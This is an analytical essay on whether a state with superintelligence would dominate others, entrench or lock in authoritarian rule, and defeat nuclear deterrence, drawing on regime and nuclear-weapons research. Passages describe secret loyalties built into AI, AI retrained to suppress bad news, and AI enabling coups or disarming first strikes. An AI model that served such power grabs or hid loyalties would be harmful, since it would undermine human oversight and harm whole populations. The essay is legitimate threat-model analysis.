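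American ambitions grew with American power, but power alone would have been a poor guide to which countries the United States would try to rule. It never invaded Canada in the 20th century, though Canada was nearby, rich and easy to overpower. Congress had promised not to annex Cuba and kept its word, though it reserved a right to intervene there. The United States granted the Philippines independence in 1946.

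### The atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, yet it did not conquer the Soviet Union or anyone else. This at first seems to be the best evidence against Panickssery's reader.

The American nuclear monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. The United States had about 13 bombs in the middle of 1947, while a war plan from that year called for 34 to attack 24 Soviet cities, according to *Nuclear Reactions* (Bell, 2021), a study of how states behave after acquiring nuclear weapons. American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun Western Europe while a long bombing campaign wore down Soviet industry. They thought they would win in the end, but that their allies would suffer terribly. The monopoly did not deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that going to war over the city would be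 neither prudent nor sound.

American soldiers also wanted to go home. Thousands rioted in January 1946 to speed up their return, and the armed forces shrank from more than 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. Bombs could have destroyed Moscow, but governing Russia afterwards would have taken an enormous army that American voters would not have supplied. Superintelligence could remove nearly all these obstacles if it could disable an army like the Soviet Union's before it moved and then police the country with machines. Moral reluctance might remain, but it was only one of several reasons for restraint in 1948, and nobody can say how much restraint it would have produced by itself.

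Bell notes that some American journalists, senators and senior officers called for a preventive war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1945 that the United States could use its temporary superiority to impose disarmament on everyone else. Russell was no imperialist, so his remark suggests that a monopoly readily leads people to think about stopping rivals.

The official proposal was the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity, inspect every country and punish violators, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would keep its bombs until these controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have to stop developing its own. The plan was generous by historical standards, but the Soviet Union wanted the United States to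 destroy its bombs first and rejected the plan. The United States wanted to prevent a rival bomb but would not fight a war to do so.

The United States made the same choice about China. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev was not interested, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Stopping China would have meant bombing a country of some 700 million people. A state with a superintelligence might be able to sabotage a rival's data centres without killing anyone or admitting responsibility, so it would probably show less restraint.

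Although the United States conquered nobody during its nuclear monopoly, its aims grew greatly. It had traditionally avoided permanent alliances, but in 1949 it promised to help defend 11 countries in Europe and North America, and by 1955 it had added commitments to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Greece, Turkey and West Germany. Bell argues that the bomb made these commitments feasible because the threat of nuclear attack replaced troops the country no longer had. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted overseas bases that would last 50 to 100 years.

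The bomb was one of several causes. American officials began planning the bases in 1943, two years before the first nuclear test, and they also feared the Soviet Union. Western Europeans wanted the alliance too, so it was very different from the conquest of the Philippines. Still, the United States acquired interests across the world that it did not have in 1939. Someone who asks only whether a powerful state will invade its rivals can miss much of what it comes to want.

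Drexel stresses how short the American nuclear monopoly was. Many of the scientists thought their lead would last, but it was over in four years. After the Soviet Union acquired large bombs that could reach American territory, Washington scaled back some of its secret operations in Eastern Europe. This is evidence that the possibility of retaliation helped restrain Washington, and it suggests that an unbreakable monopoly would have led to bolder American behaviour.

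### What other states did with the bomb

In 1963 American intelligence analysts tried to predict how a nuclear-armed China would behave. They wrote in one paragraph that a few weapons were unlikely to change its foreign policy much, and in the next that China would feel much stronger and would probably become more assertive. A senior official added a footnote calling the two statements "somewhat inconsistent". The first was closer to the truth. After it got the bomb, China fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it had already fought in Korea and India without it.

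The Soviet Union took on more abroad as its power grew. Stalin turned down Kim Il-sung's request to invade South Korea in 1949. He agreed in early 1950, after the first Soviet nuclear test and the Communist victory in China, and told Kim that the Soviet bomb made the Americans less likely to interfere. A Communist Korea was an old aim that now looked less risky to pursue. By the 1970s, Moscow was sending arms and advisers to Angola and Ethiopia, where it had hardly any interests in 1949. It never attacked Western Europe, where an invasion could have brought nuclear retaliation. The Soviet record therefore supports the idea that ambition grows with power, but gives little evidence of how far Soviet ambition would have grown without an equal opponent.

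Bell offers a theory of such differences, based on three questions about a state's position:

1. If it faces a serious threat to its territory or is already at war, it uses the bomb to fight harder.
2. If it is safe but depends on a stronger ally, it uses the bomb to act more independently.
3. If it is safe and growing stronger, it expands its interests. If it is safe but declining, it mainly props up its allies and defends what it has.

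The answers to the second and third questions can apply together. Britain was safe, declining and dependent on the United States when it acquired a usable bomb in 1955. It then promised its allies more and worried less about American opinion, especially in 1956, when it joined France and Israel in attacking Egypt after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal. American financial pressure soon forced it to withdraw. Bell's earlier article, *Beyond Emboldenment* (2015), concludes that the bomb made Britain more assertive but not more aggressive. Michael Cohen objects in *The Effects of Acquiring Nuclear Weapons* that these categories are hard to tell apart, and that the British evidence does show at least limited, short-lived aggression. The invasion of Egypt supports his point.

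South Africa is the most relevant of these cases because its government denied the vote to most of its people and feared for its survival. In 1975 it sent troops deep into Angola, where it was fighting forces backed by the Soviet Union and Cuba. The American help it expected never came, and afterwards it avoided such large operations for fear of drawing in the Soviet army. After acquiring nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, it became willing to attack deep inside Angola again. South African veterans are often reluctant to attribute this change to the bomb, and military spending had also risen more than sixfold during the 1970s. But Bell argues that the army had already been capable of such attacks in 1975 and that fear of escalation had held it back.

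But South Africa's goal did not grow beyond keeping white rule and its position in the region. When Cuban and Soviet forces left, President F. W. de Klerk dismantled the weapons. An authoritarian state can become more violent in pursuit of an old aim and later give up the means. But South Africa gave up its weapons when sanctions were hurting it badly, and a state with a superintelligence might be immune to them.

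These are only a handful of countries, and the theory doesn't account for some of what they did. Bell and Miller's *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, a broader statistical study, reaches a similar conclusion. It compares pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. An earlier estimate had implied that pairs in which both had them were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. With better methods, Bell and Miller found no significant difference. When only one state had nuclear weapons, the pair had more low-level conflict but no more war, apparently because nuclear states expand their interests and so have more disputes.

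That last result comes closest to the case of a state with the only superintelligence. It suggests that such a state would bully others more, and in more places, without rushing into conquest. But nuclear weapons are poorly suited to anything short of mass destruction, and a state that used them even once would face worldwide outrage. A superintelligence could also help with blackmail, sabotage, persuasion and occupation.

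Bell's questions give an uncomfortable answer for China, which has no stronger ally. If its leaders feel seriously threatened, the theory predicts they would press harder against the source of the threat. If they feel safe, it predicts expansion, since a country that had just built a superintelligence would surely be growing stronger. Bell insists that new weapons help states pursue the goals they already have without changing their preferences. But when a goal is as vague as more influence in the world, almost any new demand can count as part of it.

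### Powers that held back

Ming China is the usual counterexample to the claim that states want more when they can do more. Between 1405 and 1433, the court sent the admiral Zheng He on seven voyages, reaching as far as East Africa, with fleets that no state on the Indian Ocean could match. The first fleet carried about 27,000 people. Zheng collected tribute and gifts but founded no overseas empire, and the court then stopped the voyages.

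Ming China was more aggressive than its decision to end Zheng He's voyages suggests. Zheng's men fought a king in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, and took him to China as a captive. The emperor who launched the voyages also led armies against the Mongols and annexed Vietnam, which his successors held until a revolt drove them out after about 20 years. The court gave up the voyages partly because they were expensive and the northern frontier was dangerous. The case supports the view that rulers' priorities matter, since several European states later made different choices with smaller fleets. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, which might have let the Ming court keep Vietnam, defeat the Mongols and continue the voyages.

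West Germany and Japan after 1945 are better counterexamples. Both became rich enough to build powerful armies and nuclear weapons, and neither tried to recover the empire it had lost. New constitutions and a horror of war help explain why, but neither country was ever free to do as it liked, since American troops were stationed in both and protected them from the Soviet Union.

On this evidence, a state that controlled a superintelligence would very probably pursue its existing aims harder, and would probably find new ones within a few years. It is much less clear that the state would want to govern everyone. Britain took ports and one island from China, which it could defeat at will, and the United States left Canada alone. But these states also had to consider the cost of occupation, the reaction of rival powers and the patience of their own people. The reader's prediction assumes that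 all three constraints have disappeared. In that situation, preventing a rival superintelligence seems a likelier motive for worldwide control than a desire to rule countries such as Brazil.

### Who can restrain the ruler

The cases so far treat each state almost as one person. Jessica Weeks, a political scientist, looked inside authoritarian governments in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) to find out which ones start conflicts. She sorted them by two features. One was whether other members of the elite could punish or remove the leader. The other was whether the leader and those around him were civilians or soldiers. This gave her four types:

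| | Elite can restrain the leader | Leader rules personally |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian** | Machine | Boss |
| **Military** | Junta | Strongman |

Weeks judged how personal a leader's rule was from experts' answers to questions such as whether high office depended on the leader's favour and whether he personally controlled the security forces. She then compared how often different governments between 1946 and 1999 started militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Machines were no more likely than democracies to start them, but juntas, bosses and strongmen were. She argues that civilian officials tend to be wary of war and can punish a leader who starts a foolish one, whereas officers are readier to use force. Personal rulers, in her account, have no officials who can punish them, and the kind of person who wins that much power is often comfortable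 with violence.

Earlier research using the political scientist Barbara Geddes's classification pointed the same way. *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Peceny and Butler, 2004) reports that single-party regimes were somewhat more peaceful than other dictatorships and personal ones more prone to conflict. Brian Lai and Dan Slater dispute the cause. In *Institutions of the Offensive* (2006), they found that military regimes started more disputes than single-party ones, and that whether one man dominated mattered little. Their result is more reassuring about China than Weeks's, because China has a strong ruling party and a civilian leader.

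In Weeks's terms, China after Mao was fairly close to a machine, but Xi now looks like a boss. Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues built rules for sharing power and replacing leaders, so that nobody could rule as Mao had. Susan Shirk argued in *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018) that Xi was taking the country back to personal dictatorship. *The Party's Interests Come First*, in the London Review of Books, points out that he has no clear deputy and no obvious rival. According to GIS Reports' *Xi's power consolidation and military calculus*, his purges have reduced the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, to himself and one general, whose job is to root out corruption.

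Several writers infer that war has become more likely. The Strategy Bridge's *Fewer Checks, More Balancing* made this argument in 2018, and according to GIS Reports, the purges have raised the chance of an attack on Taiwan, at least for now. The inference is reasonable but weak. Weeks's findings are averages across many countries, and most of the disputes she counted were far smaller than an invasion of Taiwan. China's last major war, against Vietnam in 1979, came as Deng was restoring collective leadership, and Xi has not started one in 14 years in power. The purges have removed most of the army's top commanders, which may leave it poorly prepared to invade, but they have also removed people who could have advised Xi against invading.

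Superintelligence could weaken this restraint. If a leader could plan and fight a war without generals, a machine regime could become a boss regime without a purge. Davidson and his co-authors fear that the same could happen to an elected government.

Superintelligence might also change the kind of wars authoritarian leaders fight. Much of the concern about personal rulers is that nobody dares tell them the truth. Foreign Policy warned in February 2024 that Xi's China had become the sort of dictatorship prone to "disastrous miscalculations and costly wars". An AI adviser that was honest and far better at strategy than any general might talk Xi out of a war he would lose, but if he would win, it could just as well tell him that.

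## Whether AI would make authoritarian rule permanent

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identified 280 authoritarian regimes that held power at some point between 1946 and 2010, and found that the median regime lasted 14 years. The CCP has lasted much longer, ruling China for 77 years. To make an authoritarian regime permanent, AI would have to indefinitely prevent everything that has brought dictatorships down in the past.

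These political scientists use "regime" to mean a ruling group and its rules for choosing leaders. A regime can outlast several dictators, and when it falls, another autocracy may replace it, as happened in Iran after the monarchy fell in 1979 and the clerics who replaced the shah set up their own. About 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes therefore produced a democracy. Still, a new autocracy can be much better than the old one, and lock-in would prevent even that improvement.

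### How dictatorships have ended

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, examined how individual dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008. He excluded those who died naturally or left office through a constitutional procedure such as an election, and could establish what happened to 303 of the rest. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *How Dictatorships Work*, counted how whole regimes ended between 1946 and 2010. A dash in the table marks a category that the book did not use.

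| | Dictators forced out | Regimes ended |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 68% | 35% |
| Election | – | 26% |
| Popular uprising | 11% | 17% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 10% | – |
| Insurgency | – | 8% |
| Insiders changed the rules | – | 8% |
| Assassination | 7% | – |
| Foreign intervention | 5% | 4% |
| State broke up or joined another | – | 2% |

The two figures for coups differ partly because a coup often replaces one general with another and leaves the regime in place. Svolik also counts any removal by insiders as a coup, while Geddes and her co-authors count only those by the military.

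Coups have become rarer. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, they removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s but less than 10 percent in the decade to 2012. The share removed by revolts rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War. Long-serving rulers are especially likely to die in office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *After Putin* (2022) examined leaders since the Cold War, other than monarchs, who had ruled for at least 20 years. Death ended the rule of 31 percent of them, revolts 24 percent and coups 10 percent. Xi is 73 and has ruled for 14 years.

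### Coups and the people who run the machines

A coup needs only a few officers, because lower ranks usually obey orders. AI that monitored every officer's messages and movements could find many plots before the plotters acted. If a plot went ahead, armed machines could defend the palace.

Dictators already build special forces for this purpose, often recruiting them from their own region or ethnic group. Geddes and colleagues found that almost 10 percent of dictators with such a force began to interfere with army promotions in a given year, compared with just over 5 percent of those without one. The researchers think the force makes interfering safer because its members would lose everything if the dictator fell, and so will fight to the end for him. Obedient machines would fight just as hard, and the dictator would not have to reward them.

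Geddes and her co-authors describe an insider's choice between loyalty and rebellion as an inequality. Its terms include the chance *p* that the regime survives, the chance *q* that the insider keeps a good post if it does, and the penalty *C* for having opposed a regime that survives. AI surveillance would raise *p* and *C*, which would make rebellion less attractive. But AI that replaced officers would lower *q*. A general who expects to be replaced by a drone army has less to lose by rebelling, and he knows he will soon be unable to rebel at all. A ruler might therefore be in the most danger while automating the army, although he could disguise what he was doing. Officers often mistake a new presidential guard for reinforcements, and a drone army would look like ordinary modernisation.

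Even after automation, the ruler would depend on the people who trained the AI, maintained the data centres and held the passwords, and they could become his new rivals. Wang Dongxing, who commanded Mao's bodyguards, protected him for decades. Less than a month after Mao died in September 1976, Wang's men arrested Mao's widow and her three closest allies. An engineer who built a secret loyalty into the AI could be in an even stronger position than Wang, who needed his men to cooperate.

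The ruler could use AI to watch the engineers, but he would have to know that this AI was loyal, and he probably could not check that himself. He could also divide control so that no engineer could change the system alone. This objection is a good reason to doubt that any one dictator would be safe forever. But if the head of the AI programme overthrew Xi and took over his machines, China would have a new dictator with the same means of staying in power.

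### Death and succession

Every dictator eventually dies, but the regime usually survives. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. The regime was still in place at the end of the following year in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent after other kinds of exit. However, Xi Jinping has concentrated great power in his own hands, and Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) say in their book chapter *Why Dictatorships Fall* that a crisis is especially likely when such a ruler dies.

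A dictator who wants an orderly succession has to choose an heir, who may then try to take power early. Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up the presidency of Kazakhstan to a chosen successor in 2019 but kept control of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, the successor took over that post as well and had one of Nazarbayev's most powerful allies arrested. Losing power can also be dangerous. In the data from Geddes and colleagues, 69 percent of leaders of personal dictatorships were exiled, imprisoned or died violently after losing office.

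AI could solve part of this problem. If it obeyed Xi until he died and then obeyed the heir he had named, the heir could not seize power early and no rival could seize it later. AI might also lead to medicines that let rulers live much longer. But an orderly succession does not guarantee that the heir will want what Xi wanted. Deng Xiaoping kept the Party in power after Mao but abandoned most of Mao's economic policy.

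Only an AI that enforced a dead ruler's wishes against his heirs would stop them from changing his policies. Some rulers might want such an AI, but others might not, since they would have to trust their own judgement about a future they could not foresee. An AI that obeyed whoever held office would preserve the Party's power but let later leaders change its policies.

### Revolts and obedience

People in a dictatorship usually hide their opposition, so nobody knows how many others share it. A protest that the police fail to stop shows people that they are not alone. More of them join, the regime looks weaker, and officials begin to change sides. In Romania, Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest where a crowd of about 100,000 turned against him, a risk that a good surveillance system would have warned him about.

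If AI could identify silent dissenters, as Amodei expects, the government would know how widespread opposition was, while citizens still would not know what others thought. The police could then arrest likely organisers before a crowd formed.

AI could not remove people's reasons for rebelling, and some protests have no organisers to arrest. In November 2022, after a fire killed at least ten people in Urumqi, protesters in several Chinese cities demanded an end to zero-Covid lockdowns. China had one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems, but police traced some protesters through their phones only after the protests. The government soon dropped the policy, though probably more because of its enormous cost than because of the protests.

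A dictator's greatest weakness is that his soldiers might refuse to fire. A soldier may have relatives in the crowd, or may try to guess which side will win because he fears that the next government will put him on trial. AI that reliably obeyed its owner would not refuse for either reason, so research that makes AI follow instructions could also help a dictator. He could not rely on AI that sometimes disobeyed, though it would be dangerous to him and to everyone else.

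### Elections and war

More than a quarter of the regimes that ended did so through an election. Some were military governments that had already agreed to give up power, while others expected to win. Poland's Communists opened 35 percent of the seats in the lower house to competition in June 1989, and the opposition won all of them. Better forecasts would have warned the Communists of this result, and AI propaganda might have won them some votes. China's leaders hold no competitive national elections, so they face little risk of losing power this way.

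Foreign intervention ended only 4 percent of regimes, but it is the threat that using AI at home can do least to prevent. Another state with better weapons could defeat even a government that watches its own citizens closely. Economic collapse could also weaken a regime, although one that no longer relied on paid soldiers and officials would need less money to survive.

### What AI already does for the Chinese government

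*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the best-known statistical study of AI and repression in China, is a few years old and concerns facial recognition. It combined records of local unrest with government contracts. ScienceBlog reports totals of 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest, local police bought more facial recognition AI, mostly in the next quarter, along with more high-resolution cameras.

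Showing that the AI worked was harder because police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might have suggested that it caused protests. The economists instead used the weather, which affects how common protests are. They found that the weather had less effect where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that the result was not just due to some cities being richer or more modern.

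Police forces that bought more of the technology also hired fewer new staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs. This gives some support to Anthropic's claim that AI reduces the need for human enforcers, though hiring fewer staff is far from replacing them. Repression also helped the industry. Within two years of winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, many of them for commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

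Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China is stable mainly because of AI. Their measure of unrest also comes from news reports, so if local governments that bought AI became better at keeping protests out of the news, the technology would look more effective than it was. Their follow-up, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese facial recognition in years of unrest. These countries' institutions tended to get worse at about the same time, but the purchases may have been a symptom of this decline rather than its cause.

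More recently, in March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of about 133,000 examples assembled to teach a language model to find sensitive posts. The topics included corruption, labour disputes and Taiwan. One example used an old idiom, "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", which describes followers deserting a fallen leader. A language model can interpret that meaning, which a filter for forbidden words would miss.

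The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, published a broader survey, *The Party's AI*, in December 2025. It describes Chinese authorities using AI in policing, courts and prisons, and companies including Tencent and Baidu selling automated censorship to other businesses, although people still do part of the censors' work. The Chinese government is also supporting language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean that it could use to monitor conversations few of its officials can read.

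In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned an account apparently linked to a Chinese government body. The user had asked ChatGPT to help design a system for tracking the movements of Uyghurs and other people the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built the system. The report is good evidence that some officials want such tools, but little evidence of how well the tools work. The evidence as a whole shows that AI makes repression cheaper and broader, but not that it has saved any regime that would otherwise have fallen.

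### The theory of lock-in

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that totalitarian regimes have had two main weaknesses. The first was succession, since Stalin's and Mao's heirs were less fanatical and relaxed the system. The second was the outside world, because people could compare their lives with those of foreigners, and even members of the elite lost faith when other countries did better. Caplan thought technology could reduce the first weakness, by prolonging rulers' lives or helping them identify loyal subordinates, and that a world government could remove the second.

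He guessed a 5 percent chance that a worldwide totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. He put the chance at 25 percent if the number of independent countries fell to one, and at only 0.1 percent if it did not fall at all. These figures were based on judgement, but the difference between them shows how much he thought foreign competition mattered. If China locked in its government at home, it would still have neighbours to compare itself with.

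"AGI and Lock-in" (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution that relied on AI could probably pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions drift from their founders' aims because members die, change their minds and interpret old rules in new ways. The paper argues that AI need not have any of these problems. Engineers could store an AI's aims as digital data, keep copies in many places and compare them regularly to correct errors. If a new situation made the rules unclear, the institution could restart an original copy of the AI and ask what it would have wanted.

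The argument depends on two large assumptions. The first is that someone can build AI that does what its designers intend, which nobody can currently guarantee. The second is that the institution is powerful enough that no outsider can destroy it. If both assumptions hold, the argument is persuasive, because copying data accurately is much easier than keeping generations of officials loyal. But accurate copies would also preserve any mistake in the original aims, including one that eventually led the AI to turn against the regime.

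### How low the risk of collapse must be

If a regime has the same chance *s* of surviving each period, its chance of surviving *n* periods is *sⁿ*. A regime with a 99 percent chance of surviving each year would have about an even chance of collapsing within 69 years and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 459 years.

Geddes and colleagues found that about 13 percent of military regimes collapsed in a given year, compared with about 2 percent of monarchies, the most durable kind of authoritarian regime. The next table starts with the rate for monarchies, followed by hypothetical cases in which AI has lowered it.

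| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Even a regime 20 times as stable as a typical monarchy would probably collapse within 1,000 years. A permanent regime would therefore need more than much better surveillance than any existing government has. Every remaining danger to it would also have to become extremely unlikely, including dangers nobody has thought of. But a regime that is far from permanent could still outlive everyone it now governs and their grandchildren.

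The calculation also depends on the risk staying the same, and it might not. If a regime had a 10 percent chance of collapsing in its first century and that risk halved every century afterwards, it would have about an 81 percent chance of never collapsing. On a much smaller scale, Svolik finds that the longer individual dictators rule, the less likely their inner circle is to remove them. A regime that steadily improved its AI and eliminated its enemies might also become less likely to collapse over time.

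The risk could also rise, because each new AI system might be less loyal than the last, and a government that refused to upgrade might fall behind foreign rivals. Lock-in therefore seems possible in principle but much harder than entrenchment. AI a little better than today's might keep the CCP in power decades longer than it would otherwise last. Keeping it there for thousands of years would require almost perfect control of AI and no serious rivals abroad.

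### Whether bad information would bring the regime down

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think longtime rulers fall to protests partly because they get bad information. Surrounded by "yes men", they lose touch with the public. In "Spirals of Delusion" (Foreign Affairs, 2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could make the problem worse. If citizens hide their opinions and officials falsify their reports, AI trained on this material will repeat the errors. Rulers who trust it will then make bad decisions that generate more misleading data. Democracies make mistakes with AI too, but journalists and voters can expose them.

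In 1958 Chinese officials reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the real figure was about 200 million, so the government took grain from villages that had none to spare. AI with satellite images of the fields could have caught the lie. A superintelligence could probably also learn a great deal about people's opinions from what they bought, where they went and how they spoke, even if they never stated those opinions. The problem described in the essay is therefore more serious for today's AI than for superintelligence, unless the rulers trained their system to avoid unwelcome conclusions. Xi might not punish an AI for bad news as Mao punished critics of his policy, but his engineers could retrain it until it stopped reporting bad news.

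A regime can survive bad information. The famine that followed the false harvest reports killed tens of millions of people, and the Party stayed in power. A failing government could survive even worse mistakes if machines replaced the soldiers and officials who might turn against it. Its citizens would suffer from those mistakes and could not remove the people who made them.

### Whether secure rulers would repress less

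Some people hope that a government nobody could overthrow would treat its citizens more gently. Censorship and mass arrests are expensive, and rulers use them partly out of fear. If drones could stop any violent uprising, the CCP might have little reason to care what people wrote about it. It might even welcome criticism as a way to learn which local officials were corrupt.

Secure rulers may plausibly use some kinds of repression less, but history offers little support for this as a general rule. Stalin had already defeated his main rivals when he launched the Great Terror, in which the secret police recorded more than 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. He may still have felt threatened, but that would mean a powerful ruler can remain afraid. In the Geddes data, monarchies collapse least often and are also the least democratic kind of dictatorship on a standard scale. Repression may help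 keep them safe, so this does not prove that security makes rulers harsher, but it doesn't suggest that security makes them liberal either.

Rulers also repress people for reasons other than fear of losing power. The CCP adopted the one-child policy to limit China's population, and officials forced many women to have abortions or undergo sterilisation. A more secure government could pursue such policies with less resistance.

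A ruler's insecurity can benefit citizens, because a ruler who needs support has to offer something in return. "To Repress or to Co-opt?" (2021), by the political scientist Xu Xu, found that Chinese local governments that acquired digital surveillance arrested more activists and spent less on public services. A ruler with obedient machines would have even less need to win support, since neither strikes nor mutinies could threaten him. Complaints about schools and hospitals would be harmless to him, so he might allow them, but he would not have to act on them.

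## Whether superintelligence would let one state dominate the others

Whatever their ambitions, China's rulers could dominate other countries only if they had a large enough lead. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, and defined it as enough technological and other advantages for "complete world domination". A state might gain one by developing weapons that nobody could resist, or by growing its economy so fast that every other economy became insignificant.

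Bostrom's definition is very demanding, and a state could do great harm without meeting it. For example, China could take Taiwan and dictate Japan's foreign policy but still be unable to disarm the United States.

### The military route

The military route would go roughly like this:

1. One state's AI becomes much better than its rivals' AI at research and engineering.
2. It designs better sensors, drones, missiles and cyberattacks.
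3. The state builds these in large numbers before its rivals can catch up.
4. It uses them, or threatens to, and its rivals cannot retaliate badly enough to deter it.

The fourth step is the hardest, because nine countries have nuclear weapons. Some of them could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities, an ability strategists call a secure second strike. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* therefore defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable all other states' arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

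Amodei is not sure that nuclear weapons would deter a state that had a "country of geniuses", because AI might find and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He also thinks a state might take over another country using only surveillance and propaganda, leaving no clear moment for a nuclear response. He accepts that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

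Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear deterrence would probably survive. They argued this in Foreign Affairs in 2025 and later discussed it weapon by weapon in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining sonar with satellite images of wakes and measurements of the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull. But the defending navy could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers.

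The attacker would also have to find every submarine, since each could carry up to 200 warheads. Suppose ten were at sea and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If those chances were independent, it would have a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten (0.95¹⁰). Even with a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, it would have about a 10 percent chance of missing at least one. The chances might not be independent, however, because a breakthrough in detection could expose the whole fleet at once.

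Other parts of a nuclear force have their own protections. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks. AI is well suited to spotting trucks in satellite images, but an army can hide them under netting and build decoys. Missile defence is very difficult. The United States is considering a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Destroying a government's command centres might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to disrupt nuclear command, but an attacker could not test one on the real network without risking a war.

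The political scientist James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even a state without advanced AI would have cheap countermeasures. It could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance, or have a general choose the direction of an attack by flipping a coin in private, which no AI could predict. Fearon complains that if people can assume AI has any ability that physics allows, no defence is possible and there is no point in discussing policy. Edward Geist of RAND thinks AI might even help the side that is hiding, by acting as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

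The best reply to these analysts is Pimpale's argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that disarming a nuclear power has always been too expensive, not physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country building missiles wins. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the country building interceptors would win. It could then afford radar satellites to watch every ocean, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s, which in this example would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

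Pimpale's own figures suggest that even a tenfold saving would be difficult. At two American rocket companies, research and overheads make up between half and two-thirds of spending, and the rest goes on producing the rockets and providing launches. If AI eliminated research and overheads but left the other costs unchanged, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To save more, AI would also have to make components and assembly much cheaper. Pimpale thinks it could, since an instrument that helps a satellite find its orientation can cost more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

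Analysts also disagree about how much of an enemy's arsenal a first strike would have to destroy. China has roughly 600 warheads, so an attack that destroyed 90 percent of them would leave about 60. Most academic strategists would call that a failure, but American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A ruler who was willing to lose a few cities could attack with a smaller lead. In 1957 Mao told Communist leaders in Moscow that if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. He may have been bluffing, since China had no bomb at the time.

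A lead of a few months would probably not let any state disarm a major nuclear power. A lead of ten years might. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a LessWrong post, argues that nuclear weapons would protect a country without comparable AI only temporarily.

Even if nuclear deterrence survives, it will not protect every country. Winter-Levy says nuclear threats work best when a state's territory or its government's survival is at stake. They would make it extremely dangerous for China to invade the United States, but Taiwan and Vietnam have no nuclear weapons, and Japan relies on an American president's willingness to risk American cities to defend it. A Chinese superintelligence would endanger these countries long before it gave China a decisive strategic advantage.

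### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson examines the economic route to dominance in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls his conclusions tentative. Today a rich country cannot quickly produce more workers. If AI and robots did all the work, it could keep spending its output on more of them, which would raise its output further. Growth would then speed up, and a bigger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

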